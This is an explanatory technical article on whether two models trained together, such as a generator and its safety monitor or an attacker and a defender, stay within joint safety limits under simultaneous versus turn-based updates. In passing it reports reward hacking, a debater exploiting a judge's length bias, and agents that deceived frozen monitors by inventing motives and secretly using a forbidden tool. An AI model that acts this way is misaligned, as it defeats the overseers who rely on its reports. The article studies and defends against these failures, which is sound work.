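# Does update order matter when interacting models are trained together under safety constraints?

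## What does it mean to update two models together or in turn?

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Ordinary training adjusts one model against a fixed target, but several methods for making models safer train two models at once. One model writes text and the other scores it, attacks it, argues with it or monitors it, so a change in either model affects what the other should learn next. The developer can update the models together, computing both steps from the same starting parameters, or in turn, computing the second model's step after the first model has changed. Numerical analysts call these options the Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel methods, after two ways of solving systems of equations by repeated approximation. For safety, the question is whether two models that would stay within a limit when updated in turn can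 break it when updated together.

### Four pairs of models

The most familiar pair is a policy and its reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that acts, which for a language model means writing replies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and the policy then trains to write replies that score well. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, a policy that trains long enough against a fixed reward model tends to find replies that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. To address this, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps training the reward model alongside the policy. For each mathematics problem, a rule-based checker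 picks a correct solution from the policy's own attempts, another language model rewrites it into a wrong one, and the reward model learns to rank the correct version higher. The safety property, that high scores go to good replies, depends on both models, because the reward model has to judge the policy's current replies correctly, and those replies change as the policy trains.

Trainers usually add a second protection, a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and its initial version. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt s and possible replies a, it is

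KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)].

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours replies the old one would rarely have written. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, though some recent training runs leave it out.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studies another pair, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rephrases a seed request, harmful or harmless, to try to make the defender misjudge it. A judge model compares two answers at a time. The defender earns reward for helping with harmless requests and for steering harmful ones towards safe related information, and the attacker earns reward when the defender does the opposite. The safety property is a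 low rate of successful attacks, which can only be stated relative to the attacks the defender receives.

In debate training, two models argue before a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one debater, Alice, solve a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticise the solution. A weaker, frozen model judged whether Alice's answer was right by voting eight times. Alice's reward was r, the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. Training must preserve the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. When Alice trained alone, this accuracy fell steadily as her reward rose, but it held for much longer with Bob present. Bob could also ruin it when the researchers let him write at any length, because he then won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text.

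The last pair is a generator and its monitor. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent carries out a task with tools, and a monitor then reads the whole record and writes an accusation or an all-clear. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claim. The monitor receives +c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct all-clear and −c for anything else, while the agent receives its task reward minus λ times the verified penalty. The safety property is that deception does not get past the monitor, and it fails if the monitor is frozen. In a search task with a forbidden tool that revealed the answers, an agent built on Qwen3-4B used the tool 97.3% of the time after training against a frozen monitor, and 0.0% after training against a monitor that kept learning.

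The two models can cooperate rather than compete. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a feedback agent to help a conversation agent, and rewarded the feedback agent for the improvement its advice produced.

### The two updates in symbols

Let x stand for the parameters of one model and y for those of the other. Let u(x, y) and v(x, y) be the directions in which training pushes each of them when the pair is at (x, y), and let η be the step size. A simultaneous update is

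xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η·u(xₖ, yₖ)
yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η·v(xₖ, yₖ)

and a sequential update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η·u(xₖ, yₖ)
yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η·v(xₖ₊₁, yₖ).

*Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) presents simultaneous and sequential updating as one algorithm with two branches that differ by one subscript. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large, so the update directions are u = −y for x and v = x for y. If both start at 1 and the step size η is 0.1, x moves to 0.9 under either order. Then y moves to 1.1 under simultaneous updating but to 1.09 under sequential updating, because the second player responds to x = 0.9 instead of x = 1. The gap of 0.01 is the square of the step size, and the gap after a single round generally scales with that square.

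With more than two models, a schedule can mix simultaneous and sequential updates. *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes any schedule by a "delay pattern", a list of which blocks of parameters use which other blocks' fresh values. An empty list is Jacobi and a full one is Gauss-Seidel. For example, a monitor's update might use the generator's newest parameters while the update to a reward model trained alongside them still uses the old ones.

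Whether two models are updated together or in turn depends on what information each step uses, not on when it runs. For example, a trainer might collect one batch of text from both models, apply a step to x, and then apply a step to y computed from the same batch. The second model is updated later, but its step doesn't use xₖ₊₁, so the update is simultaneous. A practical test is whether the two steps could run at the same time on separate machines with the same result.

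Published descriptions often don't match this test. Zhang and colleagues describe "alternating policy gradient steps" for their two agents, but both steps use the same batch, and they note that the steps can run in parallel. Hong and colleagues update the policy and then the reward model, but on solutions that the policy wrote before either update. Paulus and colleagues do the same with attacker and defender, and rightly contrast their method with the usual cycle of training an attacker, hardening the defender against it and starting again. All three methods are therefore simultaneous. *MAGIC* (2026) is sequential because it freezes the attacker while the defender trains and then swaps them.

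The debate experiment is an unusual case because Alice and Bob are two roles of one model with one set of parameters. Each batch holds roughly equal shares of both roles, and both contribute to the same step, so the update is simultaneous. But an update meant to train Bob also changes Alice, which the separate symbols x and y do not capture.

### What update order is not

Experiments that compare "joint" with "alternating" training often change something besides the order, most likely the phase length, which is the number of steps one model trains while the other stays frozen. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker and the defender swap every N steps. With N = 1, they alternate single steps. As N grows, each comes closer to a best response, the best policy available to it against its frozen partner. Phases can also be unequal. The schedule in *Attacker Diversity Reduction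 in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) gives the attacker two training jobs for each defender job, and the second job uses new attacks from the updated attacker. If simultaneous training does better or worse than turns of several hundred steps, the length of the turns could explain the result as easily as the turn-taking.

The models' relative learning rates are a separate choice from whether they update together or in turn, because a fast model and a slow one can both step from the same old parameters or take turns. Li and colleagues let the monitor learn on a faster timescale than the agent. The ratio of the agent's step size to the monitor's shrinks towards zero, so the monitor has practically finished adapting before the agent has moved much. Taking turns with a long monitor phase would have a similar effect.

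Staleness is the age of the partner's parameters, or of the data, used in an update. It occurs even with a single model, when some machines are still generating replies with an old version of the policy after others have updated it. *KnitTrans* (2026) defines the staleness of a token as v′ − v, where v is the version that wrote the token and v′ is the version trained on it. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, varied the maximum staleness allowed in the training data and found that early learning slowed as the maximum rose, most of all at eight versions. For a pair of models, simultaneous updating amounts to a staleness of one partner step. A defender that trains on attacks stored ten rounds ago has older information than that, even though the models update in turn. Staleness can also be deliberate. Paulus and colleagues generate their training text from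 running averages of each model's past versions, and report that such data makes training more stable.

The order in which models speak is separate from the order in which they are updated. Alice answers before Bob criticises, but both learn in the same step. In Li and colleagues' game, the agent finishes its task before the monitor reads anything, but this does not determine whose parameters change first. Which model should commit to a strategy first is a separate question about incentives.

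### Separable and coupled constraints

A safety constraint puts a limit d on a measured quantity g. A pair of models is feasible when it satisfies all its constraints, and the slack in a constraint is d − g.

Some constraints are separable, meaning that each applies to one model and can be checked without the other model's parameters. For example, a cap on the generator's KL divergence from its starting version is separable because the calculation doesn't involve the monitor. If all the constraints on a pair of models are separable, and each model satisfies its own, update order cannot make the pair infeasible.

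A coupled constraint's value depends on the models jointly, as with the rate of harmful outputs that the monitor misses. Suppose the generator writes something harmful on 10% of test prompts and the monitor misses 15% of those cases. The missed-harm rate is then 1.5%, which leaves half a percentage point of slack under a 2% limit. If the monitor's miss rate rises to 25%, the missed-harm rate becomes 2.5% and breaches the limit, even though the generator hasn't changed. In real pairs, the monitor's miss rate also depends on what the generator writes. For example, the agents that Li and colleagues trained against fixed monitors learned to invent respectable motives and blame unrelated causes.

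Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, illustrate coupling with cars at an intersection, where one car's action is not enough to tell whether a collision will follow. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, point to a more serious consequence: a violation by some players can leave another with no feasible response. Whether a constraint is coupled can also depend on how it is measured. A monitor's false-alarm rate is separable when measured on a fixed set of harmless transcripts, but coupled when measured on the generator's current outputs.

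Most of the systems above do not enforce a hard limit of either kind. They include safety in the reward, and even the KL term usually penalizes drift without capping it. To judge whether these systems "stay within a constraint", an evaluator has to choose a threshold for a quantity that training only pushed in the right direction.

Training two models with separate rewards usually aims at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no model can gain by changing only its own policy. Under constraints, only changes that satisfy the constraints are considered. In a small example from Alatur and colleagues, two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 and share a payoff of 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. A safety cost of 1 arises only when both choose 2, and the average cost may not exceed one half. Both choosing 1 is an equilibrium because an agent that switches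 alone lowers the payoff from 3 to 2. Both choosing 2 would give a higher payoff but exceed the cost limit.

### Three meanings of "preserves safety"

The strictest meaning is per-step safety, where the constraint holds after every update. In a sequential round, that includes the intermediate point (xₖ₊₁, yₖ), where only one model has been updated. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) designed a method for a single model that moves from one safe policy to another with a chosen high probability, so that training can stop at any time. They contrast it with primal-dual methods, which adjust a penalty on violations during training. Primal-dual methods can converge to the best policy in some settings, but they do not guarantee that the constraint holds along the way. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the standard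 reasons to care: collisions in autonomous driving and injuries to workers near robots. The same need arises with language models when someone uses or audits an intermediate version, or lets an agent act through live tools while it is still learning.

Convergence means that the parameters settle. It doesn't guarantee safety, but without it the final model depends on when training stops. Lee and colleagues recount that in the toy contest over xy, simultaneous steps spiral outwards forever, while alternating steps stay bounded but don't settle. Kenton and colleagues explain that convergence matters for oversight because nobody can pick out the best checkpoint without the true answers, so training has to reach a good policy and stay there.

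Safety in the limit means that the constraint holds at the point to which training converges. Li and colleagues prove this separately from convergence for their agent and monitor. Under standard assumptions, their updates reach the set of equilibria, although they call convergence in practice an open problem. They also prove that the equilibria are free of deception if the verifier's worst average scoring error stays below c/2 and the penalty exceeds the gain from deception. Their experiments are consistent with that threshold. With the full verifier, whose estimated error was about 0.18c, the agent never used the forbidden tool. Without the checks that match the monitor's quotations against the record, the error rose to about 1.01c and the agent used the tool 99.86% of the time.

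A pair of models can stay within the safety limit at every step and never settle, or settle at a point that breaks the limit. It can also break the limit for most of training and still end up safe. Li and colleagues' runs are of this last kind because they start from an agent that earlier training had made deceptive.

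## When does updating in turn keep a joint safety constraint satisfied?

Two models that update in turn will stay within a joint limit if each update is checked against that limit before it is applied, using the other model's current parameters. The proof is short and applies to any kind of model, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet in real training. It also doesn't show that training converges or that the final pair performs well.

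### The induction argument

Write the joint constraint as g(x, y) ≤ d. Training starts from a feasible pair and repeats these steps:

1. The first model proposes new parameters x′ while its partner stays at y.
2. The trainer measures g(x′, y). If the result is at most d, x′ replaces x. Otherwise the first model keeps x.
3. The second model proposes y′, and the trainer checks it in the same way against whichever x is now in place.

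Every pair that this procedure produces is feasible, including the pair halfway through a round. The first pair is feasible, and the trainer accepts a move only if the new pair passes the check. If the trainer rejects a move, the pair stays the same, so every move that starts from a feasible pair also ends with one.

Take the earlier generator and monitor, where 10% harmful outputs and a 15% miss rate give a missed-harm rate of 1.5% under a 2% limit. Each model could do its own job a little better by becoming less careful, the generator by refusing fewer requests and the monitor by raising fewer false alarms. If the generator moves first, it can write harmful text on up to 13.3% of prompts before the missed-harm rate reaches 2%. The monitor's check then uses the new figure of 13.3%, and any rise in its miss rate fails. If both had checked against the old partner, the monitor's miss rate could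 have risen to 20%, and the two changes together would have produced a missed-harm rate of 2.7%. (In a real pair, the trainer has to run the current monitor on the candidate generator's outputs, because the miss rate depends on them.)

*Decomposition algorithms for generalized potential games* (Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone, 2011) proves a version of this result for any number of players. Each player moves straight to a best response instead of testing a proposal, but chooses only among moves that keep the group inside a shared feasible set, which has the same effect as the check. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) uses the same induction for teams of agents that must satisfy a safety constraint in every state they visit. Each agent in turn picks from the actions that leave the team in a region where a backup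 policy can keep it safe. The agent always has at least one such action, because its current one qualifies.

The argument doesn't require convexity or a common goal, so it covers opponents as well as partners. A move can be a single gradient step or a phase of a thousand steps, as long as the new version is checked before anyone uses it. If an agent acts through live tools while it learns, every step puts a new version into use, so every step needs a check.

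### What the argument assumes

Training has to start from a feasible pair. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that finding one is NP-hard even for two players and constraints that are linear in each player's strategy when the other's stays fixed, so no known method handles every case efficiently. Some cases are easy. With a single constraint, Alatur and colleagues ignore the reward and look for the joint policy with the lowest cost, which is feasible if any policy is. Under a limit on missed harm, a generator that refuses every request would be a feasible start but not a very useful one. When training begins outside the limit on purpose, as in Li, Liu and colleagues' runs, the induction guarantees nothing until the run first reaches a feasible pair.

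Each update must also be checked against every constraint it could break, including those that only the other model has to satisfy. *The Gauss-Seidel Method for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials* (Nie, Tang and Xu, 2020) gives an example in which only the second of two players has to keep x₁ + x₂² at or below 1. From (0, 1), the first player moves to x₁ = 2, after which no value of x₂ satisfies the constraint. In another of the paper's examples, the first player must keep x₁ ≥ x₂ and the second must keep x₁² + x₂² = 2. Taking turns sends the players round (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) forever, and (−1, 1) breaks the first player's constraint. The same thing could happen at a company where the monitor's developers enforce the missed-harm limit while the generator's developers watch only the generator's refusal rate.

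Each new version has to be checked against the current version of the other model. If the generator's developers test a new version against last week's monitor, and the monitor has changed since, the test no longer guarantees that the pair satisfies the constraint, even though the two models never update on the same day.

Accurate measurement is probably the hardest condition to meet with language models, because a missed-harm rate is an estimate from a sample. If 45 of 3,000 test prompts lead to missed harm, the observed rate is 1.5% and the true rate is below 2% with about 95% confidence. If 6 of 400 do, the observed rate is the same, but the true rate could be close to 3%. A careful trainer would accept the first result and reject the second. The chance of missing a violation also grows over a run. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of letting a violation through, a run of a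 thousand moves would have a 63% chance of at least one.

Finally, keeping the old parameters has to be safe. This fails if the limit tightens during training, or if the test gets harder because new attacks arrive or a better verifier catches more harm. Li and Azizan faced this problem because their agents learn the safety check while using it. They proved that the backup policy never becomes less safe from one round to the next, so an action that passed an earlier check also passes a later one. Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions. For neural networks, they replaced the exact check with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training. The resulting method violated constraints less than earlier methods in their tests, but the induction no longer guarantees that every update is safe.

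### Why simultaneous moves can break the limit

Suppose n models share a limit on a sum, x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ d, and the slack is s. Each model checks its move against the others' old values, finds that it can add s, and does so. The total was d − s, and after the moves it is

d − s + n·s = d + (n − 1)·s.

For example, three agents might share a limit of 100 tool calls an hour while making 70 between them. Any one of them could add 30 more and stay within the limit, provided the other two didn't change. If all three add 30, they make 160 calls and exceed the limit by 60, even though each individual check was correct given what the others were doing at the time. Giving each agent a fixed share of the 30 spare calls, a method from distributed predictive control, would prevent this.

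Separable constraints avoid the problem, because each model's check gives the same result whether its partner is old or new.

In many groups of models, some members constrain each other and others don't. Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu (2022), in *Priority Based Synchronization for Faster Learning in Games*, treat two agents as coupled if one's move could change the other's payoff or feasible actions. An agent that wants to change its action draws a random priority number and moves only if its number is the highest among the agents it is coupled to, so uncoupled agents can move at the same time. They proved that this faster schedule keeps the long-run outcomes of one-at-a-time learning. Those outcomes can change when agents move together without such a rule. By the same reasoning, a developer with two generator-monitor pairs that share no constraint or training signal could update the pairs in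 parallel and alternate updates only within each pair.

### A worked example with two agents

The two-agent game of Alatur and colleagues is small enough to follow exactly. Its reward matrix is [3 2; 2 4], and only the joint choice of action 2 has a cost. If p₁ and p₂ are the agents' probabilities of playing action 2, then

reward = 3 − p₁ − p₂ + 3p₁p₂
cost = p₁p₂ ≤ 1/2.

The matrices come from the paper, and the paths below were worked out from them by hand. Both agents start at 0.5, with a reward of 2.75 and a cost of 0.25. While p₂ stays at 0.5, the reward is 2.5 + 0.5p₁, so the first agent maximizes it by setting p₁ = 1. The constraint allows this because the cost is then exactly 0.5.

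If the agents take turns, the second agent updates when p₁ is already 1. The reward is then 2 + 2p₂, so the second agent would also gain by playing action 2 more often, but the cost equals p₂ and the limit keeps p₂ at or below 0.5. The first agent has no better move either, so the pair stays at (1, 0.5).

If the agents update at the same time, each responds to a partner at 0.5 by moving to 1. The cost is then 1, twice the limit. In the next round, each has a partner at 1 and is allowed only 0.5, so both return to 0.5 and the cycle repeats.

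| | In turn: (p₁, p₂) | Cost | Reward | Together: (p₁, p₂) | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2.75 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Round 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 3.00 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Round 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 3.00 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Round 3 | (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 3.00 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The simultaneous path breaks the limit in every other round. It never converges, so it has no end point that could be safe. Its cost averages 0.625 over a cycle, which would break the limit even if it applied only to the average over training.

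The overshoot is also larger than the linear formula predicts. With two agents and a slack of 0.25, the formula gives an overshoot of 0.25, but the actual overshoot is 0.5. Either agent's move alone would add 0.25 to the cost, but both together add 0.75, because the cost is a product and each move increases the amount the other adds.

If each agent goes only halfway, the pair still violates the constraint. It lands at (0.75, 0.75), the midpoint between the two single moves (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), where the cost is 0.5625, above the limit. Under a linear constraint, the midpoint of two feasible points is always feasible. This feasible set isn't convex, so a straight line between two feasible points can pass outside it.

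Jordan and Kamgarpour ran into the same difficulty in pure theory. The usual proof that an equilibrium exists uses a map that moves all players to their best responses at once, and shows that the map leaves some point unchanged. When the feasible set isn't convex, this map can send players outside it, so Jordan and Kamgarpour built theirs from best responses made one player at a time.

Simultaneous moves don't always fail, even in this game. If both agents start at 0.2, neither has an incentive to choose action 2, and both orders lead to (0, 0) with a cost of zero. The order matters when both agents have an incentive to move towards the limit.

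### An algorithm that adopts one change per round

Alatur and colleagues made this kind of turn-taking into a general algorithm, coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games (CA-CMPG). They had first shown that Lagrangian duality, which replaces the limit with a penalty, fails in the two-agent game. In a Markov potential game, several agents act over H steps in a shared environment. When one agent alone changes its policy, its expected reward changes by the same amount as the potential, a single function shared by all agents. In a fully cooperative game, the potential is the shared reward.

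In each round of CA-CMPG, every agent computes a policy within ε/2 of its best response, holding the others' policies fixed and keeping the joint policy feasible. Because the other policies are fixed, this is an ordinary single-agent problem with constraints, for which good methods exist. The agents then compare how much each would gain. If the largest gain is more than ε/2, only the agent with that gain adopts its new policy. Otherwise, the algorithm stops.

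All the agents compute their proposals from the same old policies, and could do so in parallel. Applying only one proposal protects the constraint, but it means that a round with n agents solves n problems and discards n − 1 of the answers.

The algorithm converges because every adopted change raises the potential by more than ε/2 and the potential's total rise is bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1, one agent's total over H steps can't vary by more than H, so counting one change for each of the n agents, the potential can't rise by more than nH. The algorithm therefore stops within 2nH/ε rounds, or at most 80 for two agents, ten steps and ε = 0.5. At that point no agent can gain more than ε by a feasible change of its own, and the joint policy is feasible by the induction argument.

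This proof assumes that the agents know how the environment works and that each proposal is exactly feasible. The authors warn that the algorithm can get stuck at an infeasible policy if the single-agent solver may exceed the limit by even a small amount. When the agents have to learn the environment from samples, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability 1 − δ. The algorithm may then call its solver up to 4n²H/ε times, so it limits the chance of failure in each call to εδ/(8n²H), which keeps the total at or below δ/2. A trainer who checks a language model thousands of times would similarly need to limit the chance of error in each check to keep the total chance small.

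The number of samples needed depends on ζ, the slack that any agent can secure by its own choice however the others behave. In the two-agent game ζ is 0.5, because either agent can bring the cost to zero by playing action 1. If the agents can query a simulator freely, the number of samples they need grows at most in proportion to H⁸/(ε³ζ²), ignoring logarithms and the numbers of agents, states and actions. If they have to stay safe while learning by acting, the bound becomes H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), where c is a safety margin no larger than ζ. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32. These are upper bounds, and agents may need far fewer samples in practice, but they suggest that exploring safely takes many more samples than learning from a simulator.

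The second bound also needs the stronger assumption that whenever an agent updates, it has a policy available that leaves a slack of at least c, given the other agents' current policies. This rules out cases in which earlier updates have left no slack.

In the paper's experiments, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid with a limit of 0.1 collisions on average, and eight agents played a congestion game with a cost limit of 0.5. The agents knew the environment in both experiments. Average costs rose from zero almost to the limit.

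Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, object that CA-CMPG needs central coordination, which may be impossible when the agents are competitors, as in an energy market. In their method, agents learn without taking turns and observe only a shared state and their own actions, rewards and costs. The method reaches an approximate equilibrium that satisfies the constraint, but it may violate the constraint during training, as Jordan and Kamgarpour later noted. A laboratory that trains both models has less reason to accept that risk, because it already controls the update schedule.

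### What taking turns costs

Because only one model updates at a time, training can stall at a point that changing both models together would improve. Suppose one model controls x, the other controls y, and they share the payoff x + 2y, with x and y both at least 0 and x + y at most 1. At (1, 0), raising either number breaks the limit and lowering x reduces the payoff, so neither model changes. The payoff there is 1, but at (0, 1) it is 2. To reach (0, 1), the first model would have to lower x, reducing the payoff, before the second could raise y. The payoff and constraints are all linear, so the stall comes from the shared limit alone.

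The result also depends on which model moves first. If the first model moves first from (0, 0), it uses all the slack and training ends at (1, 0). If the second model moves first, training ends at (0, 1). CA-CMPG would choose the second model because that model's gain is larger, but CA-CMPG would also get stuck if it started from (1, 0). The loss is small in the two-agent game, where turn-taking stops at a reward of 3 and the best feasible policy earns about 3.09 by having both agents play action 2 about 71% of the time.

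Li and Azizan call the outcome of turn-taking "person-by-person" optimal rather than team-optimal, meaning that no agent can improve it alone. They accept this weaker result because searching over joint changes takes so much computation. With five agents and ten actions each, one round of turn-taking examines 50 options in each state, while a joint search examines 100,000. The gap is smaller for two models, so the trainer might be able to propose an occasional joint update and check it as a whole before either model adopts it. The induction argument would still hold, since the trainer would be checking the exact pair of models that the update produces.

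Some feasible sets have parts that players can reach only by coordinating their moves. In an example from Jordan and Kamgarpour, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and a pair is feasible only if (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) lies between 1/111 and 1/11, so both numbers must be above ½ or both below it. If only one player crosses ½, the product becomes negative and the move fails the check. Players who update in turn therefore stay on the side where they started, however many turns they take. Two models that must agree on a message format would face the same obstacle if the developer wanted to change the format.

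Even without a stall, the first model to update can use up the slack. In the generator and monitor example, the generator's move to 13.3% used the whole half-point of slack, so the monitor couldn't reduce its false alarms at all. This is safe, but the developer may well have preferred to divide the slack differently. Li and Azizan warn that one agent may pursue so much reward that the others have no safe actions left. Their induction guarantees that each agent can keep its current action, but that may be the only one available. They shuffle the order of the agents at random in every round, which stops the same agent from always going first but doesn't reserve any slack for the later ones. A pair exactly at its limit is also more exposed to measurement error than one with slack left.

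Taking turns also doesn't guarantee convergence. Facchinei and colleagues adapt a classic example in which three players minimize the same function, each choosing a number between −10 and 10. When the players take turns making exact best responses, they stay within their limits at every step but approach a cycle through six points, none of which is an equilibrium. To prevent this, Facchinei and colleagues penalize large moves by adding τ times the squared distance moved to the function each player minimizes. With τ = 0.5, the same players reached an equilibrium in eight rounds.

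For games with a potential and one shared feasible set, if the regularized sequence converges, its limit is provably an equilibrium, given some continuity conditions and a convex problem for each player. With only two players, the regularization isn't needed. The limit is also feasible, because every point in the sequence satisfies g ≤ d and g is continuous. Nie and colleagues show that the continuity conditions matter. In one of their two-player games, turn-taking converges to (1, 0), where the first player could still improve by moving to 0. That move is allowed only when x₂ is exactly zero, and x₂ stays slightly positive along the whole path, so the first player can never make it.

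## How much does the order change in a single round?

In a single round, the effect of update order scales with the square of the step size, as the contest over xy illustrated. The models' progress scales with the step size itself, so shorter steps reduce the effect of order faster than they reduce progress. The effect can favour either order, and a short calculation gives its size and direction.

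### The formula

The order affects only the second model's step, which follows v(x, y) if the two update together and v(x + ηu, y) if they take turns. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives

v(x + ηu, y) = v(x, y) + η·(∂v/∂x)u + terms of order η².

The second model multiplies its direction by η before stepping, so its sequential step differs from its simultaneous step by

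η²·(∂v/∂x)u + terms of order η³.

The matrix ∂v/∂x measures how much a change in the first model alters the second model's next update. In the contest over xy, v = x, so ∂v/∂x = 1. With u = −1 and η = 0.1, the formula gives −0.01, which matches the difference between 1.10 and 1.09 found earlier.

For a joint constraint g(x, y) ≤ d, the change in y has to be multiplied by the rate at which g rises with y:

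g(sequential) − g(simultaneous) = η²·(∂g/∂y)(∂v/∂x)u + terms of order η³.

Taking turns leaves the pair safer than updating together if the product is negative, and slightly less safe if it is positive. Suppose a generator's step makes it write more harmful text. If the monitor then trains on that text and learns to catch more of it, the product is negative. If the monitor instead learns to raise fewer alarms, the product is positive.

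The square law is accurate for small neural networks. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained a single network for one step on each of two tasks, in both orders, and compared the gap between the results with the corresponding formula. The gap matched the formula to within 1% at step sizes up to 0.01, and to within about 12% at 0.1.

### Gradient steps in the two-agent game

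In the two-agent game of the previous section, the agents play action 2 with probabilities p₁ and p₂, which must satisfy p₁p₂ ≤ 0.5. The shared reward is 3 − p₁ − p₂ + 3p₁p₂, so each agent's gradient is three times its partner's probability, minus 1. Suppose both agents start at 0.7, where p₁p₂ = 0.49, and take plain gradient steps of size 0.01 without checking the constraint.

The first agent's gradient is 1.1, so it moves to 0.711. If the second agent updates at the same time, it also moves to 0.711, and the cost is 0.50552. If the second agent updates afterwards, its gradient is 1.133, it moves to 0.71133, and the cost is 0.50576. Both orders exceed the limit, and taking turns exceeds it by slightly more. The formula predicts a gap of 0.01² × 0.7 × 3 × 1.1 = 0.000231, and the actual gap is 0.000235.

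Taking turns does worse here because each agent gains more from action 2 when its partner plays it more often. Once the first agent moves towards action 2, the second has a stronger incentive to do the same.

Either move alone would be safe, since 0.711 × 0.7 is only 0.4977. Turn-taking gives protection only if each move is checked against the current partner, which would allow the first move and stop the second.

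For a few starting points, update order alone determines whether a round is safe. From (0.6962, 0.6962), the simultaneous step stays within the limit, at a cost of 0.49997, while the sequential step exceeds it, at 0.50020. The simultaneous pair also exceeds the limit on its next step.

### Operator splitting, and which model goes first

Numerical analysts met the same gap in splitting methods, which simulate a system with two interacting parts by advancing one part at a time. Blanes, Casas and Murua (2024), in *Splitting methods for differential equations*, review the simplest version, the Lie-Trotter scheme. It advances the first part for a time h with the second switched off, and then the second with the first switched off. If matrices F₁ and F₂ describe the two parts, the error in one step is

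½h²·(F₁F₂ − F₂F₁) + terms of order h³.

The expression in brackets is the commutator of F₁ and F₂, and it is zero when multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

A similar quantity separates the two sequential orders for a pair of models. Subtracting the result of updating y first from the result of updating x first gives, up to terms of order η³,

difference in x: −η²·(∂u/∂y)v
difference in y: η²·(∂v/∂x)u.

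In the contest over xy, updating y first leads to (0.89, 1.1) instead of (0.9, 1.09). For nonlinear updates like those of neural networks, the commutator is called a Lie bracket. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (2023) explains that if the bracket of two training gradients is zero everywhere, following them in either order leads to the same place. This is guaranteed for two models that don't interact, meaning that neither model's update depends on the other's parameters. Updating them simultaneously then gives the same result.

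Multiplying the bracket by the gradient of a safety measure shows which model should go first to keep that measure low. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used this calculation to predict which of two datasets a single language model should train on first, and suggested that the quantity to preserve could be a protected capability. In 1,020 trials on Llama-3.2-1B, the prediction was correct 93.0% of the time after one step on each dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 81.5% after 20 steps on each and 65.3% after 50. With AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its steps using running averages of past gradients, accuracy after 20 steps was 57.1%. Language models are commonly trained with AdamW or a similar optimizer, so a developer shouldn't expect the one-step formula to reliably predict the better order for long training phases.

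Kwapong found that the formula also stops being useful when a network has only half learned its tasks. When a network had learned the first task well, the size of the bracket early in training on the second task had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.83 with the effect of the order hundreds of steps later. For a network that had only half learned its tasks, the correlation was 0.03 in one setting and 0.29 in another. Models that are still learning from each other may well be closer to the half-learned case.

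Splitting theory also offers a more accurate scheme, Strang splitting, which advances the first part by half a step, the second by a full step and the first by another half. This reduces the error in each step to order h³, but the improvement over a long run is smaller than this suggests. Blanes and colleagues show that many Strang steps amount to the same number of Lie-Trotter steps, with an extra half-step at the start that is undone at the end. Giving one model a shortened first turn would therefore have little effect on a long run.

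### Which order follows the ideal path?

It is tempting to treat one order as correct and the other as an approximation to it. A better reference is the path the models would follow if their steps were infinitely small. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, used backward error analysis, which looks for a smooth path that the actual steps follow more closely than they follow the ideal one. With equal step sizes and one step each, the second model moves along this path in the direction

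together: v − (η/2)·[(∂v/∂x)u + (∂v/∂y)v]
in turn: v − (η/2)·[−(∂v/∂x)u + (∂v/∂y)v].

The two lines differ only in the sign of the interaction term, (∂v/∂x)u. The second model responds too little to the first model's change under simultaneous updating and too much under sequential updating, in each case by half the gap between the two schemes.

This small difference can determine whether training converges. In one of the paper's examples, with a step size of 0.2, simultaneous updates diverge and alternating ones converge. The equations imply that the distance from equilibrium grows by about 2% a round with simultaneous updates and shrinks by about 0.02% a round with alternating ones.

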